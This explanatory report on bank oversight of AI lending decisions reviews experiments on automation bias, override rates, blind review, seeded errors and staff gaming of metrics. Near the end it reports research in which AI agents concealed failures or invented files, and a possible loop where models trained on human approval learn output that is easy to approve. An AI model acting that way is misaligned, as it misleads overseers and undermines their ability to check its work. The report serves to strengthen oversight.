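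The specialists gave the AI too little weight overall. They probably saw a score of 51 as weak support for approval and went with their own impression. The message "above 50" could mean 51 or 95, so it makes an applicant at 51 look stronger. It mainly helped the specialists approve good applicants they would otherwise have declined.

However, the right threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. It was 50% in this experiment because both kinds were equally serious. A bank that declines anyone with a default risk above 10% would have to tell underwriters whether the chance of repayment is above 90%.

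The effect also varied widely between specialists. Compared with having no AI, the above-50 message improved men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by 2.6, although both groups were about equally accurate without AI. Less experienced specialists were 8 points less accurate on their own, and the AI closed about half of that gap. Specialists who thought they had little information the AI lacked gained 7.4 points, and the others gained 4.2. With 149 participants, these subgroup differences need to be replicated before a bank relies on them. They do suggest that when a senior underwriter overrides more often than a junior one, the bank shouldn't assume that expertise is the reason.

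### Why more disagreement can mean worse decisions

The model in this experiment used all the information the specialists could see, so on average they were less accurate when they overrode its recommendation. Suppose the AI is right about 82 of 100 applications, and a specialist rejects its answer on 20, including 14 it got right. She corrects six errors and adds 14, which lowers accuracy from 82% to 74%. A bank that looked only at her 20% override rate might consider her its most independent reviewer and miss the drop in accuracy.

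If both kinds of mistake cost the same, an override improves the expected result only when the recommendation is more likely to be wrong than right. Uncertain recommendations are usually still more likely to be right. If 30% of a bank's high-uncertainty recommendations are wrong, underwriters who override 100 of them at random will, on average, fix 30 and spoil 70. They need information beyond the uncertainty score to tell which ones are wrong.

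People can also correct the wrong cases. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* summarises an experiment that Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova ran in autumn 2021 with 292 students at ETH, a technical university. The students used short profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test, and could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The researchers picked human estimates that were almost identical to the model's and told the students that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

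The students adjusted the model's estimates less often than the human ones, which fits automation bias. Their adjustments reduced accuracy overall, although the loss for the model's estimates alone was small enough to be due to chance. More worrying for oversight, students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and when they did adjust a badly wrong estimate, they tended to change it by less. Counting the adjustments would have shown that students were making changes, but not that they were missing the worst errors.

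Students guessing strangers' test results from a profile are a weak guide to underwriters, who can ask for more information, such as a bank statement. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending that compared an algorithm with the usual human underwriting. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had default rates 6.8% lower. Underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but, like the students, did worse on the cases where help mattered most. These were the riskier and more complex loans, which many banks send to a person.

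This experiment compared two ways of underwriting, so it doesn't show what people would do with the algorithm's advice. The gap was wider around cutoffs where the underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's, so part of the underwriters' shortfall may come from incentives, as it did at the European bank whose loan officers edited applications.

### Lenders who knew their customers

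*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a field experiment in which disagreeing with the AI's recommendations helped. The experiment covered 428 trade creditors, companies that let their business customers pay later. These lenders subscribed to Credit2B, a credit information company whose neural network recommends a credit line for each customer. On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave about half of them, chosen at random, an on-screen slider for raising or lowering the recommended line. The lenders didn't know they were in an experiment and were risking their own money.

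After the change, lenders with the slider increased their departures from the recommendation by 18% more than the others did. In the next two months, their customers' late payments fell by 13% more than those of the other lenders' customers. Their customers' debts also became less likely to go to a collection agency. The late payments include bills only a few days overdue, which a bank would not count as defaults.

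The gains came only from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. Discretion made no measurable difference for public companies or for private ones with social media accounts, and it made late payment worse among customers whom many lenders competed to supply. But total orders grew by 68% more at the lenders with the slider, so some of them may have accepted slower payment to gain sales. A bank could face the same trade-off when a relationship manager overrides the model to keep a client.

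These lenders probably did better than the loan specialists because they had different information. A supplier may visit a customer's premises, see its orders change from week to week and hear from its staff why a payment is late. The specialists saw each borrower's income, age, months in the job, loan details and three credit scores, all of which the model had too. The suppliers also saw each month who had paid, while the specialists learned only how they had done in the practice round.

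The suppliers' results warrant some caution because the experiment lasted only two months, the researchers hadn't registered their subgroups in advance, and Costello served on Credit2B's advisory board. Credit2B's system also didn't save the slider movements, so Costello and colleagues had to infer them from the amount each customer owed. That amount differed from the recommended credit line by 62% on average.

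Encouraging people to question the AI may also help. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. This is different from asking for more overrides, because an officer may well conclude that a recommendation is right after evaluating it.

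### Advice from a discriminatory model

Supervisors often hope that a human reviewer will stop a model from discriminating. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in summer 2023 with 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, half from banking and half from human resources. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the results.

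The "applicants" were 528 members of the public. For the lending task, each had received a loan worth about €4.30, which tripled in value, and then decided how much to pay back. The bankers later chose whom to lend to in each of 12 pairs of applicants. Their pay depended on what one of their chosen borrowers returned, and averaged €4.40. The researchers randomly assigned participants to have no AI, a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, or a "fair" AI that left them out. They told participants which kind they had and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

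Most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time. But even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias.

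Even so, the advice changed whom participants chose. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The generic AI also made participants less likely to choose Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

Even a weak influence can bias decisions if it always pushes the same way. Suppose reviewers choose between a man and a woman 1,000 times and pick the woman 520 times. If an AI that always recommends the man changes 5% of the decisions, they pick the woman 470 times. They still reject the AI's advice in 47% of cases, so the divergence rate would look healthy. A bank therefore has to compare final decisions across groups, because frequent disagreement with a biased model doesn't show that its bias has no effect.

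The Commission's summaries emphasise different parts of this result. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) reported that they were as likely to follow an AI whether or not its makers had programmed it for fairness. Both summaries are accurate, because people can give two AIs equally little weight.

The bankers had no credit files to examine, and repayment in a game is not the same as creditworthiness, so real underwriters might follow a model much more closely. In interviews and workshops afterwards, thirteen participants asked for feedback on whether AI-supported decisions had been right and for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair.

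### When the score depends on which model the office uses

When two equally accurate models score an applicant differently and reviewers follow whichever score they see, the result depends on an arbitrary choice by the people who built the system. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers did this at a highly selective US university during the 2022 admissions cycle.

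Admissions officers reviewed 19,545 applications, each with a score from 1 to 10 for how likely the university was to admit the applicant. The researchers had built two models that differed only in the years of their training data. The models performed about equally well but gave different scores to 73% of applicants. For each applicant, the officers saw one model's score, picked at random. They did not know which model it came from, and they saw no measure of uncertainty. The experiment therefore shows how officers reacted to uncertain scores, but not how they would react if told the scores were uncertain.

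Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points. The 95% interval is about −0.2 to 1.1 points, so there may have been no effect. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. That is fair for the pool as a whole, but only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so an increase of 1.1 points, which the interval includes, would raise an applicant's chance by about a quarter.

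The design can't show whether the officers largely ignored the score or used it but discounted small differences. The university also presented the score as a rough guide to where officers should direct their attention, with no cutoff or recommendation. The officers had recommendation letters that the models lacked. An underwriter who sees "decline" on the screen and must justify an approval in writing might respond quite differently.

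The officers admitted high-scoring applicants much more often than low-scoring ones, so someone who compared only the scores and decisions could easily have concluded that the scores strongly influenced the decisions.

A bank could copy the design when it has two models it considers equally good. Suppose they disagree about 1,000 applicants, and the bank shows underwriters an "approve" recommendation for a random 500 and a "decline" for the rest. If underwriters approve 350 of the first group and 200 of the second, the choice of recommendation changed the decision for about 30% of these applicants. The bank can measure this without waiting to see who repays, but it can't tell from the result whether the influence was good. The figure also covers only cases on which the models disagree, which tend to be borderline.

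Other experts have also been hard to influence. Lee and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Imai and colleagues in which giving judges a pretrial risk assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. In both settings, professionals were making real decisions of a kind they had made long before the algorithm was introduced.

| Experiment | What reviewers could know that the AI didn't | What they learned about results | What departing from the AI did |
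|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfuss and Hoong | Nothing useful | Their practice scores | Lowered accuracy |
| Costello and colleagues | The customer's business and habits | Who paid, every month | Reduced late payment by little-known private firms |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Nothing about the applicant | Nothing while choosing | Lowered earnings for most |
| Lee and colleagues | Recommendation letters and school reports | No agreed right answer exists | Nobody can say |

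Before applying any of these results, a bank should check which row its underwriters resemble. Underwriters who see only a summary of the model's inputs are close to the first row, while business lenders who have known a client for ten years are closer to the second.

### Showing reviewers how uncertain the AI is

A bank that displays uncertainty hopes reviewers will take more care with doubtful recommendations, but reviewers may change their behavior without making better decisions. A bank could test for both effects by putting a yellow flag on 1,000 high-uncertainty recommendations and comparing reviewers' decisions on them with those on 1,000 similar recommendations without a flag, provided it can establish the right answer for all of them.

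| | Without the flag | With the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 40 | 120 |
| Overrides that corrected a wrong recommendation | 28 | 52 |
| Overrides that spoiled a right one | 12 | 68 |
| Net change in correct decisions | +16 | −16 |

The flag tripled the override rate, and reviewers caught nearly twice as many errors. But their decisions were worse overall because they also rejected many more good recommendations. If the bank tracked only overrides by uncertainty band, the flag would look like a success.

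The loan experiment gives an example of behaviour changing without decisions improving. When Dreyfuss and Hoong raised the score cutoff from 30 to 50 to 70, specialists became more willing to approve applicants above it and less willing to reject those below it. This was sensible, since a score above 70 is a better sign than a score above 30. But with the cutoff at 70, specialists were no more accurate than they were without AI.

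Prediction sets, which list the outcomes that remain plausible, leave reviewers with more to work out than calibrated probabilities do. Hullman and colleagues argue that a calibrated probability lets people weigh the costs of different mistakes directly, whereas a set doesn't show how likely each outcome is. They say it is still unclear how much prediction sets help people make decisions.

In lending, the prediction set often contains both "repays" and "defaults". One underwriter might decline all such applicants to be safe, another might approve them all because repayment is possible, and a third might ignore the set and read the file. Hullman and colleagues cite work showing that sets suit people who want to protect themselves against the worst case. A lender that took this approach would reject even safe applicants whenever their set included "defaults".

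The best argument for showing uncertainty is that it may prompt people to look for more evidence, a benefit Hullman and colleagues mention. The loan experiment couldn't test this because its participants couldn't call anyone or request documents. A bank can test it by showing the flag on a random half of uncertain cases and recording whether underwriters obtain anything new. It can then check accuracy on tasks with a known answer, such as verifying the income figure an AI took from a payslip.

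Reviewers may also infer uncertainty from features that were not meant to show it. Costello and colleagues worried that lenders might take a wider slider range as a sign that the model's estimate was less precise, but their results were similar after they controlled for the range. A bank that lets underwriters adjust a credit limit should still record the range it offered them.

### People who check and still miss the error

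The most detailed evidence on what reviewers do while they miss an error comes from programming. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 paid participants aged 19 to 35, most of whom described themselves as intermediate Python users. Each completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious fault that failed an automatic check in two, and had a hidden defect that passed the check in the other two. The instructions explained that the check covered only basic functions.

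In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Usable results exist for 71 tasks with a hidden defect:

| How far the participant got | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory check | 65 | 92% |
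| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 56% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 49% |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 | 42% |
| Fixed it, including two people who got there another way | 28 | 39% |

Nearly all participants checked something, but in 23 tasks the checks were generic, such as asking the agent to look over its own work. In five others, participants had proof of the defect on their screen and misread it. Participants fixed the defect in only 39% of the tasks, but a bank that counted a file as reviewed whenever the underwriter did more than the minimum would have passed 92% of them.

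Suppose an AI reads a monthly salary as an annual one. An approver can open the payslip, rerun the extraction and click "verified" without noticing the error. She finds it if she compares the salary with the pay period. A bank learns more by logging which figure she checked against which document than by counting how many documents she opened.

Participants' confidence was no better a guide to whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence ratings for missed defects were almost as high as for fixed ones. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people caught one hidden defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points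 more thorough on the one they caught. Underwriters would have a reason to report high thoroughness every time if their manager read the ratings.

Review time is an imperfect measure of how carefully people check AI advice. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, but part of the extra time went into fixing the defect after they had found it. Among the loan specialists, decisions made with the above-50 message were both faster and more accurate than those made with the full score. These specialists had no hidden error to find, and they probably spent the extra seconds interpreting the score. A ten-second approval of a 40-page file is still good evidence that nobody read it, but a bank should compare review times only for similar files and count the time spent documenting an override separately.

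Counting clicks or keystrokes could penalise careful people. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 62% of their time not typing when they resolved a defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% when they missed it. Typing speed and the distance they moved the cursor did not distinguish the two groups. The researchers also tracked eye movements and heart activity, but neither reliably indicated effective checking.

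Feedback may have helped. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. The share of tasks with extra checking stayed at about 92%, but the checks were better aimed and participants understood the results better. A bank that measured only how often people checked would have missed the improvement. Some of it may have come from practice, since there was no comparison group without feedback.

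Participants who rated themselves as more skilled also fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. New underwriters whom a bank trains only to operate its AI tool may be unable to judge its output. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the defects varied a lot in difficulty. Participants fixed 8% of the defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest.

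Seeing the AI fail also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. It does fit Dell'Acqua's formal model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, which predicts that people have less reason to stay attentive as AI gets better. A bank that measures its reviewers in the week after a publicised model fault may therefore be measuring unusual vigilance, and should measure again once the model has been working well for a while.

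## Alert levels, follow-up tests and gaming

A bank that regularly measures divergence has to decide which levels call for action. *SR 11-7 Compliance*, a blog post by Anaptyss, which sells risk-management services to banks, suggests an alert when staff override more than 5% of a model's decisions in a quarter, because this could mean the model is deficient. Anaptyss offers the figure as an example and gives no evidence for it. The post explains how to comply with SR 11-7, which US supervisors have since replaced. Even the OCC's more detailed 1997 bulletin let each bank set its own maximum override rates.

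A single upper limit also fails to detect when reviewers stop checking recommendations, which is the failure that matters most for oversight. Underwriters at Bank A, in the earlier example, override 4% of recommendations overall and 23% of the most uncertain ones. If they stopped reading the uncertain files and overrode only 3% of them, the overall rate would fall to 2%. No alert would go off, and a manager might conclude that the model had improved. The same limit produces false alarms at a small lender. With 300 reviewed cases a quarter and a true rate of 4%, the observed rate exceeds 5% by chance in about 15% of quarters.

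### Limits from the bank's own record

The bank's own history, split by product and uncertainty band, is a better starting point. If Bank A reviews 2,500 applications for one product each quarter, control limits three standard errors either side of its usual rates look like this:

| Uncertainty band | Cases | Usual overrides | Investigate at or below | Investigate at or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
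| Low | 1,750 | about 18 | 5 | 30 |
| Medium | 500 | 25 | 10 | 40 |
| High | 250 | about 58 | 37 | 78 |

A fall to 3% in the high band would mean seven or eight overrides, far below the limit of 37.

These limits detect only changes from the baseline. If nobody read the files while the bank was collecting that baseline, the usual rate already reflects inattention. A bank should therefore run blind reviews and seeded tests before it trusts its baseline. The FSB says it is generally better to set thresholds for an AI system's performance before seeing the outputs than to decide afterwards what was adequate. That makes sense for overrides too, because a manager who has already seen the override rate can choose a limit that it passes.

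If the bank knows how often the AI is wrong, it can use that error rate as another lower limit for the override rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that writes and tests software, recommends comparing the two rates, and argues that someone who never overrides an AI known to make errors isn't reviewing its work. This is sound over many cases but not over a few. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a batch of 50 has a 60% chance of containing no errors, while a batch of 500 has less than a 1% chance. The comparison works much better for figures that AI extracts from documents than for credit decisions, because someone can look up the correct figures.

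High override rates are ambiguous too. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, writes in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that a system needing frequent intervention to work correctly has design deficiencies and shouldn't go into production until someone fixes them. That seems too strict for a bank that sends only its hardest cases to people. A 23% override rate among those cases may mean the bank has chosen them well.

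### Checking the data, then the files

An investigation starts with the explanations that are easiest to check. A software update may have overwritten the original recommendations, so every case looks like agreement. The cutoff, the mix of applicants or the bonus scheme may have changed. A vendor may have altered the model without the bank noticing, which is why some banks described in the FSB's draft monitor vendors' release notes for unapproved AI features.

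If a high reading turns out to come from a data fault, the bank shouldn't wait for the remaining tests before acting, because the same fault may be affecting applications that nobody reviews. Someone needs the power to switch the model off. *Keeping an Eye on AI* gives a hiring example in which the people who assess individual applicants can ignore the AI's evaluation, while system-level overseers and compliance staff can stop the system for everyone. The EDPS says that whoever stops a system must not suffer for doing so.

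Next, someone reads a sample of files, including agreements. The EDPS gives 10% of decision logs as an example sampling rate. At Bank A, that would be 1,000 files a year, about 690 of them agreements on low-uncertainty cases. Sampling each band separately uses the readers' time better. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of how clinical AI systems reach their decisions, describes one way to do this, which is to sort the events within each group, draw a sample at regular intervals from a random starting point, hide from the assessors which system produced each event, and weight the results by group size.

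Suppose Bank A reads 100 agreements from each band and finds that underwriters should have overridden ten in the high band, three in the medium band and one in the low band. The bands contain 770, 1,900 and 6,930 agreements, so the estimated number of missed errors is 77 + 57 + 69, or about 203, which is 2.1% of all agreements. Without weighting the bands by size, the bank would report 14 out of 300, or 4.7%. The low band's estimate of 69 depends on a single file, so the bank should read more files from that band before relying on the total.

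The readers should decide each case for themselves before they see the recommendation or the underwriter's decision. Otherwise they may show the same deference the audit is meant to detect.

### Blind review and seeded errors

Reading files can find bad decisions, but blind review is better for estimating how much people defer to the algorithm. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), suggests asking reviewers to make several decisions before the algorithm does, then comparing their decisions with the algorithm's. The AP published its final guidance that July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

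The bank's software should choose the blind files at random as they arrive, so that nobody can pick easy ones. It must hide the recommendation, the score and anything that reveals them, such as a red border or a queue named "likely declines". The underwriter records a decision and a reason, then sees the recommendation and makes the final decision. The customer gets the final decision, so the test needn't change who gets a loan. Choosing 2% of Bank A's files would produce 200 blind decisions a year.

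In fraud work, analysts know that the model flagged everything in their queue. The AP suggests adding random cases that the model didn't flag, so that analysts can't simply trust the selection. Those cases may also reveal fraud the model missed.

Seeded test cases measure whether reviewers catch errors that the bank has planted. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call these errors canaries and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining for the reviewer. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, suggests a similar test in *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit. It calls the test "mystery shopping", and it involves deliberately misleading information.

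The EDPS accepts planted anomalies only where they won't affect individuals or impair the reviewers' work. A bank should therefore never attach a wrong recommendation to a live application. It can copy a closed file, change the personal details and plant the error in the copy. The system must block the test case before it triggers a credit search, a letter or a payment, and someone outside the team must keep the list of test cases. The bank should also plant copies with correct recommendations, because otherwise an underwriter who recognises a test knows to disagree.

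Before using a case with a planted error, the bank should check that careful colleagues can find the error from the documents provided. If reviewers then catch 26 of 40 errors, the catch rate is 65%, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 78%. The rate on ordinary days may be lower, because planted errors give reviewers something to find. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told American Banker that people tune out when they check something every day and never find anything wrong. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* also reports the consultant Leigh Coney's advice to share the results anonymously with the whole team.

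The repayment test comes last because it takes longest. FICO's rule of thumb is that borrowers approved through low-side overrides should perform no worse than those whose scores were just above the cutoff. The rule can be unfair to a team that is good at both kinds of override, because its high-side overrides have already removed the worst applicants above the cutoff. When a bank has many high-side overrides, FICO suggests approving a small portion of those applicants to see how they perform.

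### What each result means

| Reading | What the checks find | Likely explanation | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Blind agreement is just as high, and reviewers catch seeded errors | The model is good and people are checking it | The monitoring team sets a new baseline |
| Low | Blind agreement is much lower, and reviewers miss seeded errors | Deference | The head of lending cuts workloads and retrains staff, and compliance decides which past cases need a fresh review |
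| Low | Reviewers find errors, but managers refuse the changes | Lack of authority | Senior management |
| High | Overrides began with a new model version or share one input | A data or model fault | The model's owner, who may need to suspend it |
| High | Many reviewers override similar cases, and the loans perform well | The model lacks useful information | The model's developers |
| High | One reviewer accounts for most overrides, without good reasons or results | Poor judgement or unequal treatment | The reviewer's manager and the fair-lending team |

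Results will often be less clear than this. If blind agreement is low but reviewers catch most seeded errors, they may be deferring to the AI only on close cases, or the seeded errors may be too obvious. A second round with subtler errors would help show which explanation is right.

Evidence that reviewers defer to the AI matters for past customers as well as future ones. Data Protection Report (2019), a law-firm blog, summarised an early ICO position that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. A bank that discovers its reviewers deferred to the AI for a year may therefore have declined people unlawfully. The ICO now asks organisations to have a process for re-reviewing decisions, for example after finding one "rogue" reviewer.

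### Quotas, blame and targets

When managers judge people by a measure, those people have a reason to change the number. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value when it becomes a target. They also point out that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data for other purposes.

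Suppose a bank tells every underwriter to override at least 4% of recommendations. An underwriter who has reviewed 300 files without an override now needs 12. The easiest way to get them is to reverse the 12 recommendations closest to the cutoff, where either decision is easy to defend. Those 12 applicants then receive different decisions because of the quota. Her overrides cluster among the uncertain cases, as a careful reviewer's would, so splitting the override rate by uncertainty doesn't reveal that she was filling a quota.

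A cap on overrides has the opposite effect, because an underwriter who has reached it may approve a recommendation she knows is wrong. The AP gives the example of an intermediary who tells staff assessing insurance claims not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. The EDPS lists override frequency as a possible performance indicator, which is reasonable for a whole system but risky as a target for individual staff.

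Staff can also disagree with the AI in ways that don't matter, such as cutting a credit limit from $8,000 to $7,900. Counting only changes above a minimum size excludes these, but once staff know the minimum, some may make changes just above it. A cluster of changes just above the minimum would be a warning sign.

Reason codes fail in a similar way when busy staff choose whichever code needs no further approval, even if the bank has replaced "miscellaneous" with specific codes. A useful entry combines a code with a fact and its source, for example "income understated; back on full pay since March; employer's letter of 3 April". An auditor can check that entry against the file. Anaptyss suggests logging a standard code and a written explanation, along with who proposed the override, who approved it and how the loan performed. The bank can then see whether one code suddenly accounts for most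 overrides, and whether the loans under it perform well.

If overriding the model is too much trouble, staff may change its inputs until it recommends what they want, as loan officers did at the European bank. A bank that tightens its override rules should watch the number of reruns per application in the same month. Fewer overrides and more reruns would suggest that staff are changing inputs instead of recording their disagreement.

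An underwriter who follows the model into a bad loan can blame the model, but one who overrode it is responsible for the decision herself, so agreeing is safer. The AP notes that people may hesitate to contradict an algorithm if their employer punishes mistakes harshly. A written promise to protect staff who override the model is easy to make, so the bank should also compare how managers treat staff after a bad override and after an equally bad decision that followed the model.

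Workload targets can discourage review even when nobody intends them to. An underwriter who handles 40 files in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If an override takes an extra 30 minutes to investigate and document, two overrides leave her time for five fewer files. In a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US bank professionals, reported by American Banker, 34% named automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework and 27% named misaligned incentives. These may often be the same problem, since a person paid for speed has good reason to defer to the AI. The EDPS suggests a maximum caseload per shift, and a bank that keeps a minimum caseload should at least give underwriters credit for time spent on overrides.

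### Ways to fake a careful review

A bank can respond by collecting other evidence of review besides the override rate. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether review time falls while approvals stay constant, or fails to rise when cases get more complicated. This can catch reviewers who have started clicking through files. But a reviewer can also leave a file open while doing something else, so a long review is weaker evidence of care than a very short one is of neglect.

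Written reasons are harder to fake if they refer to something specific. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring a reason for agreement as well as for disagreement, so that agreeing doesn't involve less paperwork. Staff can get around this by pasting the same sentence into every file or having a language model write a plausible one. A bank could ask for one relevant fact that the AI's summary doesn't contain, then check a sample of those facts against the documents. Doing this for every easy case would take time that reviewers need for hard ones.

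The EDPS and Coney both recommend rotating reviewers, so that files go to people who haven't grown used to the model. Rotation achieves little if the bank moves people between nearly identical queues, or if newcomers ask the previous reviewer what to approve. It can also remove the knowledge that makes overrides useful, such as lenders' knowledge of their customers. Coney also suggests a weekly "AI skeptic", but the rest of the team may check less when checking is officially someone else's job.

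Seeded tests are harder to fake because the reviewer has to find an actual error, but staff can still warn one another or learn what test files look like. If reviewers catch the error in a test case 50% of the time on its first day and 90% by the end of the week, they are probably sharing answers, and the bank should retire the case.

Linking pay to these measures is difficult. The FSB wants banks to reward the quality of oversight decisions, while Mitchell and colleagues worry about measures turning into targets. Rewarding correct decisions on blind and seeded cases, including correct agreements, is safer than rewarding overrides, but it still gives people a reason to try to spot the tests.

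### Retraining on mistaken overrides

The FSB proposes using overrides to improve the AI system. This can go wrong if the bank treats every override as a correction. Suppose underwriters wrongly decline 160 self-employed applicants whom the model would accept, and the bank retrains the model to predict final decisions. The new model learns to decline similar applicants. Underwriters then override it less often the next year, so divergence falls and the model appears to have improved. The bank has no repayment records that would reveal the mistake, because these applicants don't get loans.

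Training on repayment avoids copying the decisions directly, although overrides still determine whose repayment the model sees.

Careless approvals can do similar damage. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in language models trained on human approval. Tired reviewers approve fluent, confident summaries, the developer counts the approvals as successes, and training produces more output that is easy to approve. They present this as a risk and haven't measured it in a bank.

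The ICO expects documented controls that keep reviewers' errors out of an AI's later decisions. A bank could mark each override as confirmed, mistaken or unresolved, and train only on confirmed overrides and on audited cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI. It should test the new model on outcomes that reviewers didn't influence, such as the results of a few randomly approved loans. If it later discovers an unreliable reviewer, it needs to know which models were trained on that person's decisions. Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, is more cautious, using records of expert reviews to monitor a system but never to retrain it.

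### Drafts and chains of actions

When a language model drafts a credit proposal, the bank has to divide the draft into parts before it can measure divergence. The parts that matter are the facts, the reasons, the conclusion and the loan conditions. A material change to any of them is a divergence, and the bank can report a rate for each. For example, if an approver corrects one of 40 extracted figures, the draft counts as changed, but the error rate for figures is 2.5%.

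Tempest-Walters proposes a record with eight fields, including the AI's conclusion and justification, whether the expert overrode the conclusion, and the corrected output. In his hypothetical mortgage case, the AI recommends rejection because of a short employment history. The expert contests this and tells the AI that the applicant has recovered from a past bankruptcy. The AI changes its recommendation to conditional approval, and the expert accepts it.

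A log that kept only the last version would show agreement, as it would with the loan officers' repeated attempts. The bank should therefore compare the final decision with the first complete draft and save every prompt in between. It should also record changes to the reasons separately, since an approver can accept a conclusion but reject the argument for it. Tempest-Walters uses a second language model to score how well each output fits policy and evidence, but acknowledges that using one opaque model to judge another is circular. He has not yet tested the scoring at scale.

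Measuring divergence for AI agents requires a different unit. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent by a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and repeating. For such a system, divergence can mean any point at which a person refuses or changes a proposed action, stops the agent or undoes what it did. The denominator of the divergence rate should include only actions that a person had a real chance to review.

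Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 loan applications and stops for review at five checkpoints in each. Reviewers make changes at 60 of the 5,000 checkpoints, in 45 applications, and ten of those changes are at the final checkpoint. The rate of changes is 1.2% by checkpoint and 4.5% by application. A bank that recorded only the final approval would report 1%.

The final approver can also miss an error. An agent looking up a borrower in the company register might choose a different firm with a similar name. It then downloads the wrong accounts, calculates every ratio correctly and writes a consistent proposal. An approver who checks only the arithmetic finds nothing wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses "contamination" for cases where an agent keeps and reuses a faulty intermediate result, and "cascade" for cases where one error affects several later steps. Even without such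 effects, about 18% of ten-step chains contain at least one error if each step is right 98% of the time and errors are independent.

Checkpoints should therefore come where a mistake would carry into later steps. For a loan file, these points are the borrower's identity, the choice of documents, the extracted figures and the recommendation. Asking for approval at every step would probably backfire, because people who get constant requests stop paying attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all its changes together.

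The FSB advises keeping records of agents' key intermediate steps, including the data and tools they used. Reviewers shouldn't rely on agents' own accounts of these steps. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures or invented files, and recommend comparing summaries with the raw action logs.

### The cost of human review

This checking can take more time than the AI saves. Hall gave American Banker the hypothetical example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. A small difference in accuracy can also have a large effect on staffing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's, a difference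 of 960 reviews over 10,000 cases.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, provides a way to decide when checking is worth the time. In his model, it pays if the error rate is above:

average time to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of fixing it now)

If an error takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to fix and ten hours to deal with if missed, the threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below that, a bank would need to check 352 outputs in a row without finding an error. It would have to start the count again for a new model version or a different kind of document. The formula counts only time, so the bank would also have to add the harm to customers who are wrongly declined.

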